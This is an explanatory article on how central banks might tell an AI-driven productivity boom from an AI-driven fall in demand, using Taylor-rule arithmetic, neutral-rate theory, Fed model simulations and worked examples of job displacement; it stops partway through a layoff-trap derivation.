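# How central banks could tell an AI productivity boom from an AI-driven fall in demand

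## What central banks are trying to tell apart

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate to keep total spending roughly in line with what the economy can produce. Too much spending makes prices rise faster, and too little leaves workers and equipment idle. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this job harder because it may let firms produce more with the same staff, but may also reduce spending if some people lose wages. The early statistics could look much alike in either case, with output per hour rising, little hiring and low inflation. The central bank then has to judge whether the economy can now produce more, people are buying less than it can produce, or both.

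Statistics on output and hours alone can't distinguish a shortage of workers from a shortage of demand, as a small example shows. Suppose an office processes 1,000 insurance claims in 100 staff hours, or ten an hour, and then installs an AI tool that raises the pace to eleven. A year later a clerk has left, and the office processes 1,045 claims in 95 hours. If the manager wanted to replace the clerk but nobody suitable applied, the office is at full capacity, and more claims would only create a queue and raise fees. If good candidates applied but insurers aren't sending enough claims to keep another clerk busy, the office is running 5 percent below the 1,100 claims it could process with those five hours filled. Output, hours and output per hour are the same in both cases. Across a whole country, though, a cut in interest rates would mostly raise prices in the first case, while in the second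 it would help people like the clerk find work.

### The terms

The *policy rate* is the short-term interest rate a central bank sets. In the United States it is the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. When the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, raises it, mortgages and business loans tend to cost more.

*Potential output* is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. An economy can exceed its potential for a while, for example by running factories overtime, but inflation then rises. The *output gap* is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential, so an economy that produces 99 when its potential is 100 has a gap of −1 percent. *Slack* means the idle workers or capacity that more spending would put to use, such as a qualified clerk looking for work whom an office would hire if it were busier.

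*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked, which is the ten or eleven claims in the example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates it for the United States by dividing an index of real output by an index of the hours worked by employees, business owners and unpaid family workers. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery buys a second oven and its two bakers make more loaves an hour, labour productivity has risen, but TFP may not have, because the bakery is using more capital. If they make more loaves an hour by scheduling the existing oven better, both have risen. The distinction matters for AI because firms are buying a great deal of new equipment.

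The *neutral rate*, which economists write as r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. If it is 1 percent and inflation is 2 percent, a policy rate of 3 percent is neutral. The terms "natural rate" and "equilibrium rate" refer to the same thing (Cleveland Fed, 2015).

A *supply shock* is an unexpected change in what the economy can produce, such as when new software lets an office handle more claims with the same staff. A *demand shock* is an unexpected change in what people and firms want to buy, such as when households that fear for their jobs put off buying a car. The textbook way to tell them apart is to look at output and prices together. A rise in demand raises both, while a rise in supply raises output and lowers prices. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary on the Fed's AI problem, concludes that policy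 should lean against an increase in demand and accommodate an increase in supply. A central bank that mistakes extra supply for extra demand will raise rates when it should cut them.

The test is much less useful in the AI case. A gain in supply and a fall in demand both hold prices down, so central banks have to tell them apart by output. But output can keep growing during a demand shortfall if capacity is growing faster. In the second story, for example, the office processed more claims than the year before and still had room for another clerk.

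### The Taylor rule, with numbers

To see how much depends on the diagnosis, it helps to have a formula that turns a reading of the economy into an interest rate. The best-known one comes from the Stanford economist John Taylor. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a rule with deliberately round numbers and found that it matched the Fed's actual decisions from 1987 to 1992 remarkably well, the main exception being the rate cuts after the 1987 stock-market crash. In the terms above it reads:

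policy rate = neutral rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − inflation target) + 0.5 × output gap

Taylor assumed a neutral rate of 2 percent and an inflation target of 2 percent. With inflation on target and output at potential, the last two terms are zero and the rule gives 4 percent.

Inflation appears twice in Taylor's formula, so a one-point rise in inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points. The Federal Reserve's *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy* explains that a central bank should raise its rate by more than one point for each lasting one-point rise in inflation. If it raised the rate by exactly one point, the inflation-adjusted cost of borrowing would stay the same, and borrowers would have no reason to spend less. The output gap has a smaller effect, with the rate rising half a point for each percent that output is above potential and falling half a point for each percent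 below.

In a hypothetical economy with inflation at 3 percent, a target of 2 percent, a neutral real rate of 1 percent and output 1 percent above potential, the rule gives an interest rate of 1 + 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 percent. Subtracting inflation leaves a real rate of 2 percent, one percentage point above neutral, so policy is holding spending back.

The rule's interest rate can change even if inflation and all other published statistics stay the same, because it also depends on the central bank staff's estimates of the neutral rate and potential output. If they decide that the neutral rate is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the rule gives 6 percent, because the formula adds the neutral rate one for one. If they keep the neutral rate at 1 percent but decide that output is 1 percent below potential, the rule gives 4 percent.

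| Policy rate when inflation is 3 percent | Output gap +1% | Output gap 0% | Output gap −1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rate 0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Neutral rate 1% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Neutral rate 2% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% |

Suppose the staff start from the 5 percent case, with a neutral rate of 1 percent and a gap of +1, and then conclude that AI has raised potential output so much that the gap is really −1. That revision alone would lower the rate the rule gives. But a lasting productivity boom would probably raise the neutral rate too, because households that expect higher incomes want to borrow and firms want to invest. If the neutral rate rises to 2 percent, the two revisions cancel and the rule gives 5 percent again.

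Suppose instead that the gap is −1 because displaced workers have cut their spending. Displacement could push the neutral rate down. Musalem (2026), the president of the St. Louis Fed, raised this possibility in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, tracing it to a smaller share of income going to workers and to greater inequality. With a neutral rate of zero, the rule gives 3 percent, compared with 5 percent for the same gap in a productivity boom. In another version of the boom, firms and households spend now because they expect gains that have yet to arrive. That would combine the higher neutral rate with a gap of +1, and the rule would give 6 percent.

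The sizes in this example are invented, and real revisions may be smaller or larger. With real figures too, faster productivity growth alone does not determine whether interest rates should rise or fall.

Taylor's half-point weight on the gap is also open to change. The Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* lists a "balanced-approach" rule with double that weight, so moving the gap from +1 to −1 lowers the rate by two points instead of one. The Fed consults several such rules but is not bound by any of them. Taylor never meant it to be, and wrote in his 1993 paper that following any formula mechanically was impractical. The rule is more useful for making disagreements explicit, because anyone who wants a different interest rate has to show which input they would change. The Atlanta Fed's *Taylor Rule Utility* lets the public do this online with their own rules.

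### Why supply is a matter of inference

No survey measures potential output, the output gap or the neutral rate, which are three of the inputs to this diagnosis. Statisticians can add up what firms produced and what buyers paid, but they have no comparable way to count what firms could have produced if they had had more customers. The Fed's chair made this a principle of policy in an August speech, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026): the central bank observes activity directly, but "We never see, and can only infer, what's really happening on the supply side."

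In 1993, Taylor measured the output gap as the distance between actual real GDP and a trend line that grew by 2.2 percent a year from 1984 to 1992. This works reasonably well while the trend is steady, but AI may be about to change it. If central bank staff assume that potential output grows by 2 percent a year when both potential and actual output are growing by 3 percent, the true gap stays at zero, but the staff will estimate a gap of about +1 percent after one year and +2 percent after two. By then, the Taylor rule will give a rate a full percentage point higher than the true gap would justify, though the error will be partly offset if the neutral rate has also risen and the staff have missed that too. Staff can just as easily make the opposite mistake and see spare capacity where there is none, because they believe in a boom that has not happened.

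A more careful estimate of potential output requires estimating its parts. Taylor noted that this means predicting productivity, how many people will want to work and the natural rate of unemployment, which is the rate that remains at full employment. AI could plausibly shift all three.

A central bank that watches unemployment instead of output faces the same problem, because unemployment can be measured but its longer-run level has to be inferred, just as potential output does. The Federal Reserve derives an unemployment version of the rule from Okun's law, a rule of thumb that output 1 percent above potential goes with unemployment half a point below its longer-run level. This version replaces half the output gap with the longer-run unemployment rate minus the actual rate. If the longer-run rate is 4 percent and actual unemployment is 4.5 percent, the formula lowers the policy rate by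 half a point. But if AI has left some workers with skills that no longer fit the open jobs, and the longer-run rate is now 4.5 percent, the formula makes no reduction.

Weak hiring raises the same difficulty. Warsh argued that when the supply of labour is barely growing, monthly job gains will naturally be low, as in the example of the office where nobody suitable applied. Low unemployment in the United States gives that reading some support, but it doesn't settle the matter, because people who give up looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed.

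The neutral rate is even harder to estimate, because economists infer it partly from the other things they cannot observe. If the economy speeds up while the policy rate is 4 percent, the neutral rate may be higher than the staff thought, so that 4 percent is not holding spending back. Or potential output may have grown, so that the extra output is not a sign of overheating. The Fed's version of the Taylor rule also uses a longer-run neutral rate, which is an average over years. A burst of data-centre building could raise the interest rate that balances the economy this year without moving that average much. Estimates of the longer-run rate also change a lot. According to the Federal Reserve's *Challenges Associated with Using Rules to Make Monetary Policy*, the median Fed policymaker put it at 2.25 percent in January 2012 and at 0.75 percent in September 2017. That revision lowers the policy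 rate the Taylor rule prescribes by 1.5 percentage points.

Even the part that statisticians can measure arrives late. The Congressional Research Service's *Monetary Policy and the Taylor Rule* lists publication lags and later revisions among the practical obstacles to using the rule. Productivity data are also so noisy that a change in the trend can take years to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs, even if it looks obvious in hindsight. Williams (2026) calls this the "recognition problem" in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*. Money and Banking compared early estimates of the US output gap with current ones for 111 quarters and found that the average revision was 1.2 percentage points, up or down, and that the early estimate had the wrong sign in 21 quarters. Under Taylor's weights, a 1.2-point revision changes the prescribed policy rate by 0.6 points,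 more than two of the Fed's usual quarter-point steps.

### Why the question is live in 2026

US productivity growth has been on an upswing since 2023, as Musalem observed, and Warsh attributed more than half of this year's growth in business investment to the AI buildout. Officials draw different lessons from this. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) describes a Fed chair who has argued that AI's supply-side benefits justify low rates, and colleagues who see clearer evidence of AI spending than of widespread productivity gains. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) found that data-centre investment was putting upward pressure on rates, while AI-driven disinflation was possible but not yet evident. In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum* (2026), Daly, of the San Francisco Fed, described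 a "technology-driven growth boom" but said that nobody knows exactly when the expected transformation from AI will come. In July the Fed appointed outside leaders for a task force to assess the economic impact of AI and other general-purpose technologies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026). Officials have not waited for its findings to set interest rates, and by November they expected to raise them further, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Consider Bigger December Rate Hike* (2026).

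## Trace what a productivity boom does to demand, inflation and interest rates

A productivity boom gives a central bank one reason to cut interest rates and another to raise them. It lowers firms' costs, which holds prices down. But it also leads people to expect higher incomes, and if they spend that money before the economy can produce more, prices go up. In 2026, several Fed economists modeled productivity booms and found that whether to cut or raise rates depended mostly on how long the gains last and how early people see them coming.

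### How expected growth raises the neutral rate

Growth affects the neutral rate through households' choice between spending and saving. Suppose a household consumes $100,000 worth of goods this year and expects to consume $102,000 worth next year. An extra dollar next year is worth a little less to it than an extra dollar now, partly because it will be better off by then and partly because people don't like waiting. It will save the dollar only if the interest makes up for both.

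Suppose the household expects its consumption to grow by 2 percent over the next year. It wants a 1 percent return just for waiting a year, and it values an extra dollar 1 percent less whenever its consumption rises by 1 percent. Saving then breaks even with spending when a dollar grows to 1.01 × 1.02, or about $1.03, which requires an interest rate of about 3 percent after inflation. If the household learns that its consumption will grow by 3 percent instead, the break-even rate rises to about 4 percent. At the old rate of 3 percent, it would rather spend more now, and borrow if it had to.

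One household can do that. A whole country can't, unless it borrows from abroad, because the extra goods don't exist yet. If everybody tries, spending exceeds what the economy can produce. The neutral rate has to be high enough to make households content to wait, and so it rises with the growth they expect:

r* = impatience + coefficient × expected consumption growth

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. The coefficient, which is 1 in the example, measures how much households dislike ups and downs in their standard of living. If it were 2, the same rise in expected growth from 2 to 3 percent would raise r* from 5 to 7 percent.

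These levels are well above the Fed's estimates of r*, because the formula leaves out other things that hold it down, such as global demand for dollar assets. At a conference in May 2026, the Stanford economist Arvind Krishnamurthy calculated that r* in the US would be about a percentage point higher without that demand, according to the Hoover Institution (2026). The formula is more useful for predicting the direction of r* than for estimating its level.

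Al Broaddus, then president of the Richmond Fed, explained the mechanism to his colleagues in May 1997. Wolman (2026) recounts in *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s* that Broaddus pictured workers borrowing to fix up their houses and firms borrowing to build new plants, although "the economy does not have the future income and output yet." Real interest rates would have to rise to hold them back. Wolman also quotes the economists Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King, who wrote in 1997 that real rates would have to rise at least one for one with trend productivity growth (a coefficient of 1 or more). Firms' need for funds also pushes real rates up. Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard told the May conference that a higher real rate would also draw out the savings that AI investment will need.

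*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a much bigger change, AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year. If markets expected that, long-term real rates should rise a great deal. (They should also rise if markets expected AI to wipe out humanity, since nobody would have a reason to save.) But the paper warns that the link between growth and interest rates depends on the time horizon. High growth causes high real rates over decades, but over a few years, while prices are slow to adjust, a real rate that is too high causes low growth. A central bank therefore can't infer the neutral rate from this year's growth figures.

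Growth in the Ramsey rule means growth in the consumption of the people who decide whether to save. Cristina Arellano, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, points out that the technology sector makes up about 15 percent of US output but only 7 percent of consumption, so a boom concentrated there may move the natural rate less than one would expect from headline growth. Inequality could matter more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which households differ and AI can automate most human labour. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 11, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6 percent to over 20. The scenario is extreme, but the Ramsey rule strongly links growth to the natural rate only if savers expect to share in the growth. People who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save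 even if average income is about to rise sharply.

### One-off gains and lasting growth

r* depends on expected growth, so a productivity gain that has already happened doesn't raise it. Suppose an AI tool makes every office 1 percent more productive this year and then never improves. Households are 1 percent richer and can spend 1 percent more straight away, since the output is there to buy. They don't expect next year to be better, so they have no reason to borrow, and r* stays where it was.

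If households expect part of the gain to disappear, r* falls. They try to save some of what they see as unusually high income this year, and the interest rate has to fall until they no longer want to save the extra. Musalem used this contrast in his May speech to explain why two kinds of productivity gain can call for opposite policies. In the textbook model he described, a temporary rise in the level of TFP lowers r*, while a persistent rise in TFP growth raises it.

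The table puts invented numbers on this, using a coefficient of 1 and assuming that consumption follows productivity.

| What happens to productivity this year | Change in growth expected for next year | Change in r* |
|---|---|---|
| Level rises 1% and stays there | none | none |
| Level rises 1%, and a fifth of the gain is lost by next year | −0.2 points | −0.2 points |
| Growth rises 1 point, and a fifth of the increase is lost by next year | +0.8 points | +0.8 points |
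| Growth rises 1 point for ten years | +1 point | +1 point |

Firms rarely lose the ability to use software, so the productivity gain from AI seems more likely to be permanent than to fade. But firms take years to adopt it. If a single invention raises productivity by about 10 percent and firms adopt it evenly over a decade, households see annual growth about 1 percentage point higher for ten years. During that decade, the effect on r* is the same as if the underlying growth rate had changed.

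The persistence of the gain also matters for inflation. In the insurance office that went from ten claims an hour to eleven, a clerk who earns $30 an hour used to cost $3.00 per claim and now costs about $2.73, so the office can cut its fees or raise them more slowly. Once the clerk's pay reaches $33, the cost is back at $3.00 and the downward pressure on fees ends. Musalem argued that a short-lived gain tends to lower costs overall, while a persistent one can raise them, because expectations of higher income push up spending, hiring and wages. He thought the productivity recovery since the pandemic was less likely to be very persistent, because it came from automation and more equipment per worker, and he left open whether AI would change that.

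### The same boom, foreseen and unforeseen

The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) simulates the same boom twice to isolate the effect of expectations. In it, Gadi Barlevy, Jonas Fisher, Will Pennington and Alessandro Villa work out an argument that their bank's president, Austan Goolsbee, made in May. They use a simple New Keynesian model, the standard kind in which prices and wages adjust slowly, so interest rates affect output. Households work and consume, and firms produce with labour alone. The central bank follows a Taylor rule, but instead of a fixed neutral rate it uses the rate that would balance the model economy if wages and prices adjusted immediately.

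The economists then raised TFP growth by 1 percentage point a year for ten years. In one run, each gain surprises households, who always expect productivity growth to return to normal in the next period. They therefore don't spend ahead of their incomes, and the neutral rate doesn't move. Wages lag behind productivity, so costs and inflation fall. Output rises somewhat above potential, which by itself would raise the policy rate, but the fall in inflation outweighs it. The rule gives a rate about 0.75 percentage points lower for as long as the boom lasts.

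In the other run, everyone knows from the start that ten years of faster growth are coming. Inflation falls by about as much as before, because firms that expect lower costs hold their prices down from the outset, and the output gap is about the same. But the policy rate rises by about 50 basis points instead of falling by 75. Since the inflation and output terms in the rule hardly differ between the runs, most of that 1.25-point difference must come from the neutral rate. It is roughly what the household arithmetic would give for an extra point of growth.

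In a real boom, people would foresee some of the gains. A straight line between the two results implies that the policy rate would stay the same if they foresaw about 60 percent of the gains, but this is only a rough guide.

Goolsbee thinks AI is closer to the foreseen boom. He told the May conference that surveys put the expected gain at roughly a percentage point a year for the next decade, so most of it would still be ahead. Axios (2026) illustrated his worry with a data-centre project that bids up the price of air-conditioning contractors and an investor who buys a boat with the gains on Nvidia shares. Goolsbee called this "counting-the-chickens type of behavior" and said it could overheat the economy. But according to the Hoover Institution, he accepted later in the conference that uncertainty about AI's effects might be a reason to wait and see.

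The economists reran the foreseen boom in the Chicago model with a central bank that keeps the old neutral rate in its formula and acts only when inflation or the output gap moves. This time inflation rises above target instead of falling, and stays there for about five years. Output overheats much more, and the central bank eventually has to raise its rate further than if it had followed r* from the beginning. Wolman notes that Broaddus complained in June 1999 that Taylor's rule, with a fixed neutral rate, changes the policy rate only after a gap has opened. Everyone in this run is certain that the gains will come, so it doesn't show what a central bank should do when they might not.

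### Do people really spend ahead?

Christopher Waller, a Fed governor on the same panel as Goolsbee, suspected that people spend less in advance of higher income than the model implies. One reason is that households used to a certain standard of living may not want to change it quickly, even if they expect to be richer. Another is that many households can't borrow against future income. Economists call them hand-to-mouth consumers because they spend what they earn as they earn it.

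The Chicago economists added both features to their model. With an empirically plausible degree of habit (a value of 0.7 for the parameter that controls it), consumption responded more smoothly, but the main results held. They also held with about one-third of consumers living hand to mouth, a share the economists consider realistic, and with both changes together. The Chicago Fed also reports that the results hold with up to 99 percent of consumers living hand to mouth. The interest rate would stop mattering only if nobody could save or borrow.

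The 99 percent result is less reassuring than it sounds because households in the model can't save as a group. There are no machines to invest in, and every bond one household owns is another household's debt. The interest rate therefore has to move until the few households who can save are content not to, and it makes little difference how few they are. The tests also show that the direction of the result is robust, but Waller's point was largely about its size.

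They don't show that real households expect AI to make them richer, either. Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed doubts that many people make that connection. But households may spend more anyway, because investors' optimism about AI raises share prices and so makes shareholders wealthier. McKay estimates that people spend about 3 cents more a year for every extra dollar of stock wealth. US share prices rose by 80 percent between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late July 2026, and he puts the extra consumption at between half a percent and 1 percent of GDP each year. The richest tenth of households own almost 90 percent of the country's stocks and mutual funds. This is evidence that people are spending the gains from AI before they arrive, but it supports the direction of the Chicago result better than its estimate of 50 basis points.

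### When the gains are late, or never come

In the Chicago simulations, productivity starts rising immediately. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), by Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan, examines a more awkward case, in which people start spending before there are any gains. It uses a larger model of the US economy, with investment and a government as well as households and firms. The model is given a *news shock*, which is a change in beliefs about future productivity. Everyone learns that productivity will be substantially higher in four quarters.

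When households expect a productivity boom to raise their incomes, they start spending more, and firms invest a little more to prepare. Potential output hasn't changed yet, so for the first year the expected boom acts as a demand shock. Output growth and inflation both go up, and the Fed raises its rate.

If the productivity gains arrive on time, potential output rises and inflation falls back towards the Fed's 2 percent target. The Fed can cut rates again, and investment growth stays high because the new technology makes capital more profitable.

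If the expected productivity gains don't arrive, the economy looks the same for the first three quarters as it would if they were coming, because nobody knows yet that the news is false. Then output and investment growth drop abruptly as people realise they won't be as rich as they thought. Inflation stays high because capacity never grew and the earlier demand has already pushed up prices. The Fed keeps its rate above normal while the economy stagnates, which results in a long period of weak growth and high inflation. A central bank in that position might attribute the fall in spending to AI displacing workers, when spending fell because the expected boom didn't happen.

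In another version, the gains do arrive but the Fed holds its rate constant throughout. Output and inflation jump much more at the start. When productivity improves, the neutral rate rises, so the unchanged policy rate becomes more stimulative when the economy needs stimulus least. Inflation stays above target even though the economy can now produce more. This weakens the argument that a central bank can ignore early inflation because AI will bring it down later.

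Inflation rises at first in these simulations but falls in the Chicago run where everyone foresees the boom. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because firms in the Chicago model benefit from lower costs at once, while those in the St. Louis model wait a year. Policy probably explains some of it too, because the Chicago central bank raises its rate as soon as the neutral rate goes up, while the one in the St. Louis model responds once inflation is above target. In the Chicago run where the bank waits, inflation shows the same early rise.

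Both models take the path of productivity as given, so they leave out the argument that low rates would help firms adopt AI. Adoption requires investment, and the St. Louis Fed authors acknowledge that higher rates could slow it down. Musalem thinks this argument relies on a lot. The technology must deliver the expected gains, the policy rate must have a meaningful effect on investment in it, and the public must keep believing in the inflation target while inflation is above it. If people stopped believing in the target, lenders would want higher long-term rates, which would reduce investment anyway.

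### When people catch on slowly

Households in these models either know the future, are wrong about it in a simple way, or never learn that growth has changed. Williams used the New York Fed's model of the US economy to study what happens when households gradually learn that productivity is growing faster.

Williams first assumed that people recognise the change immediately and that wages and prices are flexible. Consumption growth and real interest rates jump, as the Ramsey rule would suggest, but hours worked dip and investment falls sharply. Households feel richer, so they consume more and take more time off, and high real rates discourage investment. The economist John Campbell had earlier called this result "perverse", and Williams agrees that it doesn't fit experience, because investment has usually been strong when productivity grew fast.

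The result changes if people learn slowly, at a pace Williams estimated from past productivity data. At first they take the improvement for a one-time gain, so they don't feel much richer and real rates don't rise much. Consumption and investment both grow faster, and hours fall much less. Real rates rise later, as people become convinced the change will last. The economy ends up on the same path of higher growth and higher real rates either way.

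The analysis so far assumes that the new technology costs nothing to install. But firms often have to buy new equipment to get the benefit, as is typical of information technology. Williams also considered this case and found that, with slow learning, there is a large and sustained investment boom, and real rates rise earlier than they would if the gains were free. AI needs a lot of chips and buildings, so upward pressure on interest rates could begin before most people notice any change in productivity.

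With sticky wages and prices, Williams found that faster productivity growth held inflation down for a sustained period, but mainly when people were slow to recognise it. When they recognised it immediately, inflation fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the Chicago economists found that inflation fell about as much in a foreseen boom as in a surprising one. Williams warned that sizes and timing depend on the model, and this disagreement is an example. A central bank therefore can't infer much from low inflation about whether the public has already taken a boom into account.

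It isn't obvious which pattern fits AI. Williams concluded from history that an economy in the early stages of a boom tends to behave as if the gains were temporary, though he declined to speculate about AI. This time investors are already betting on gains that don't yet show in the productivity data, while many wage earners may not have changed their plans. If so, the early upward pressure on spending would come mostly from shareholders and firms building data centres.

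### Why hours can fall in a genuine boom

In Williams's simulation with flexible prices, people work less because they feel richer and want more free time. Hours can also fall because firms don't have enough customers, in which case many of the people working less would rather work more.

Imagine a town whose bakeries sell 1,000 loaves a day at $5 each, using 100 hours of work. Better ovens raise output from ten loaves an hour to eleven, so the same hours could now produce 1,100 loaves. If all the bakeries cut their price to about $4.55, customers who still spend $5,000 a day will buy all 1,100, and the bakers will keep their 100 hours. But if the bakeries are slow to change their prices and all still charge $5, customers will buy only 1,000 loaves, which now take about 91 hours to make.

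If half the bakeries cut their prices, and customers divide their money evenly between the two groups, the town buys 1,050 loaves. Output has risen by 5 percent and output per hour by 10 percent, and average prices have fallen, but hours are down to about 95. The town is producing about 4.5 percent less than it could. It has a productivity boom and a demand shortfall at the same time, even though the ovens have not permanently replaced anyone.

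If lower interest rates led customers to spend about $5,240 a day instead of $5,000, they would buy all 1,100 loaves and the bakers would get their hours back. Economists say policy *accommodates* a productivity gain when it lets spending rise enough to buy the extra output. In the Chicago simulation with surprise gains, the central bank cuts its rate and households raise their spending as each gain arrives, so output doesn't fall short of potential.

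Galí, López-Salido and Vallés (2002), in *Technology Shocks and Monetary Policy*, used a sticky-price model to assess how the Fed had responded to technology shocks. They found that both the economy's response and the Fed's differed significantly between periods. This is consistent with the bakery story, in which the effect of better ovens on jobs depends on what the central bank does, but it doesn't prove that story, because the technology or the economy could also have changed.

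In the rival real business cycle theory, as Gali and Rabanal describe it, economic fluctuations are the natural response of well-functioning markets to changes in technology, and slow-moving prices and monetary policy are of secondary importance at most. If that is right, a fall in hours worked during a boom is mostly people's own choice, and an interest-rate cut would do little good. Economists have tested whether hours fall when technology improves, but a fall alone wouldn't show whether people lost work they wanted or chose to take more time off.

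A central bank that misses the growth in potential output can also cause the shortfall. In the bakery town, staff who still believed capacity was 1,000 loaves would see sales of 1,050 and conclude that output was 5 percent above potential, when it was about 4.5 percent below. With Taylor's weight of one-half on the output gap, that mistake alone would make the policy rate almost 5 percentage points too high, though the fall in bread prices would lower the rate.

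## Trace how job displacement could leave demand short

In the bakery town, hours fell because prices were slow to adjust, and lower interest rates could bring the hours back. Unlike better ovens, AI can take over tasks altogether, which economists call *displacement*. Money a firm used to pay its staff then goes to its owners instead. That leaves demand short if the owners spend less of the money than the staff did and nobody else spends more to make up for it.

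The second condition comes from accounting. Everything buyers pay for a product becomes someone's income, as wages or profits, so an economy that sells 103 worth of goods generates exactly enough income to buy them. Demand falls short only when people want to save more of that income than firms, governments and foreigners want to borrow and spend.

### A worked example

Suppose an economy is producing at its full capacity of 100. Workers earn 60 in wages and spend 90 percent of it, while owners receive 40 in profits and spend 40 percent. Investment, government purchases and exports add 30, so demand is 54 + 16 + 30 = 100 and everything sells. AI then raises capacity to 103, while wages fall to 55 and profits rise to 48.

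| | Before AI | After AI, if firms sold everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 55 |
| Workers' spending (90%) | 54 | 49.5 |
| Profits | 40 | 48 |
| Owners' spending (40%) | 16 | 19.2 |
| Other demand | 30 | 30 |
| Total demand at the old interest rate | 100 | 98.7 |
| Capacity | 100 | 103 |

Demand is now 4.3 below capacity. If the old workforce could produce 103, firms need about 4 percent fewer hours to make only 98.7. Each hour still yields 3 percent more than before, so measured productivity would rise as much as in a boom.

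Most of the shortfall comes from the shift in income. If workers had kept their 60 percent share, they would earn 61.8, so AI has moved 6.8 of income to people who spend 50 cents less of each dollar, which removes 3.4 of demand. The other 0.9 of the shortfall would exist even if the shares hadn't changed, because everyone saves part of their extra income and the 30 of other demand hasn't grown.

Demand can fall short even if wages rise. If wages rose to 60.5 and profits to 42.5, demand would still be about 1.6 short. In the baseline model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises both output per worker and wages, but income still shifts towards capital. In the version where AI is a perfect substitute for labour, output per worker also rises, but wages fall.

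Output would keep falling below 98.7, because firms that sell less pay out less, and their workers and owners then cut their spending. If wages and profits keep their new shares, output in the example ends up at about 90, though in a real economy unemployment benefits and lower tax bills would limit the fall. The same process works in reverse, so an extra 4.3 of investment, which raises other demand by about one-seventh, is enough to bring output up to 103.

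If firms don't invest more on their own, the central bank can try to get them to by cutting interest rates. Suppose each percentage-point cut leads people and firms to spend 2 more. The central bank then has to cut by about 2.2 points, and the neutral rate has fallen by that much. Suppose instead that a rush to build data centres adds 6 to investment. Demand is then 104.7, which is 1.7 more than the economy can produce, and the central bank has to raise its rate by almost a point, even though workers have lost just as much income as in the first case.

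### How much less do the winners spend?

The example assumes a 50-point difference between what workers and owners spend, which is probably too much. *What Explains the Decline in r\*?* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2021) used seven decades of US household surveys to compare people born at around the same time, and found that the tenth with the highest incomes saved between 10 and 20 percentage points more of their income than the rest. With a 20-point difference, the income shift in the example would remove about 1.4 of demand instead of 3.4. The difference could be larger for AI profits, because firms don't pay out all of their profits and shareholders are richer than high earners in general.

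Even a 20-point difference matters if enough income moves. By 2019 the top tenth's share of income was almost 15 points higher than before the 1980s, and Mian and colleagues estimate that this group's saving rose by 3 to 3.5 percent of national income. If domestic investment, lending abroad and government borrowing don't change, other households have to absorb that extra saving by saving less or borrowing more, and interest rates fall until they do. Among baby boomers, the top tenth saved more than earlier generations had, while the other nine-tenths saved less. Total saving may hardly change when this happens, so it is a poor test of whether inequality is pushing down the neutral rate.

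This evidence also limits what one can expect from the Ramsey rule. In an update of the standard estimates, slower growth explained, on average, less than a quarter of the fall in r* between 1980 and the 2008 financial crisis. Most of the fall came from a residual that includes any change in people's desire to save. Mian and colleagues think rising inequality fits the timing better than the ageing of the baby boomers, whose share of income went up and down while r* fell steadily. But the residual could include many other things, such as longer retirements.

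*The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026), a post by Sophia Cho and John Williams on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, finds that r*, the neutral interest rate, has fallen together with the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, over the past 25 years. A neutral rate 1 point lower goes with a labour share about 2.5 points lower. Cho and Williams treat r* as the cause and the labour share as the effect, and think common factors such as growth and life expectancy probably influence both. Their estimate therefore doesn't imply that r* would fall by a point if AI took 2.5 points of income away from workers.

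### Why firms might keep replacing their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms might go ahead with layoffs that destroy demand, even when every firm can foresee exactly that result.

Suppose an industry pays workers $100 per task and AI can do each task for $30, saving $70. A displaced worker recovers $30 of the lost $100 from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. The industry has ten equal firms selling at the same price, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

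In general, if *w* is the wage, *η* the part of lost wages that workers recover and *λ* the part of their income they spend in the industry, each automated task costs the industry *ℓ* in sales:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Each of the *N* firms has *L* tasks and chooses what share of them to automate, *a*. It saves *s* per task, the wage minus the cost of AI, but some tasks are harder to hand over than others, and *k* measures how fast the installation cost rises. With *ā* for the average share across all firms, the change in a firm's profit is:

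L × (s·a − ℓ·ā − ½k·a²)

A firm's own choice makes up only 1/*N* of the average, so it counts only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost demand. If the firms decided together, they would count all of it:

- each firm's own best share = (s − ℓ/N) / k
- jointly best share = (s − ℓ) / k
- difference = ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

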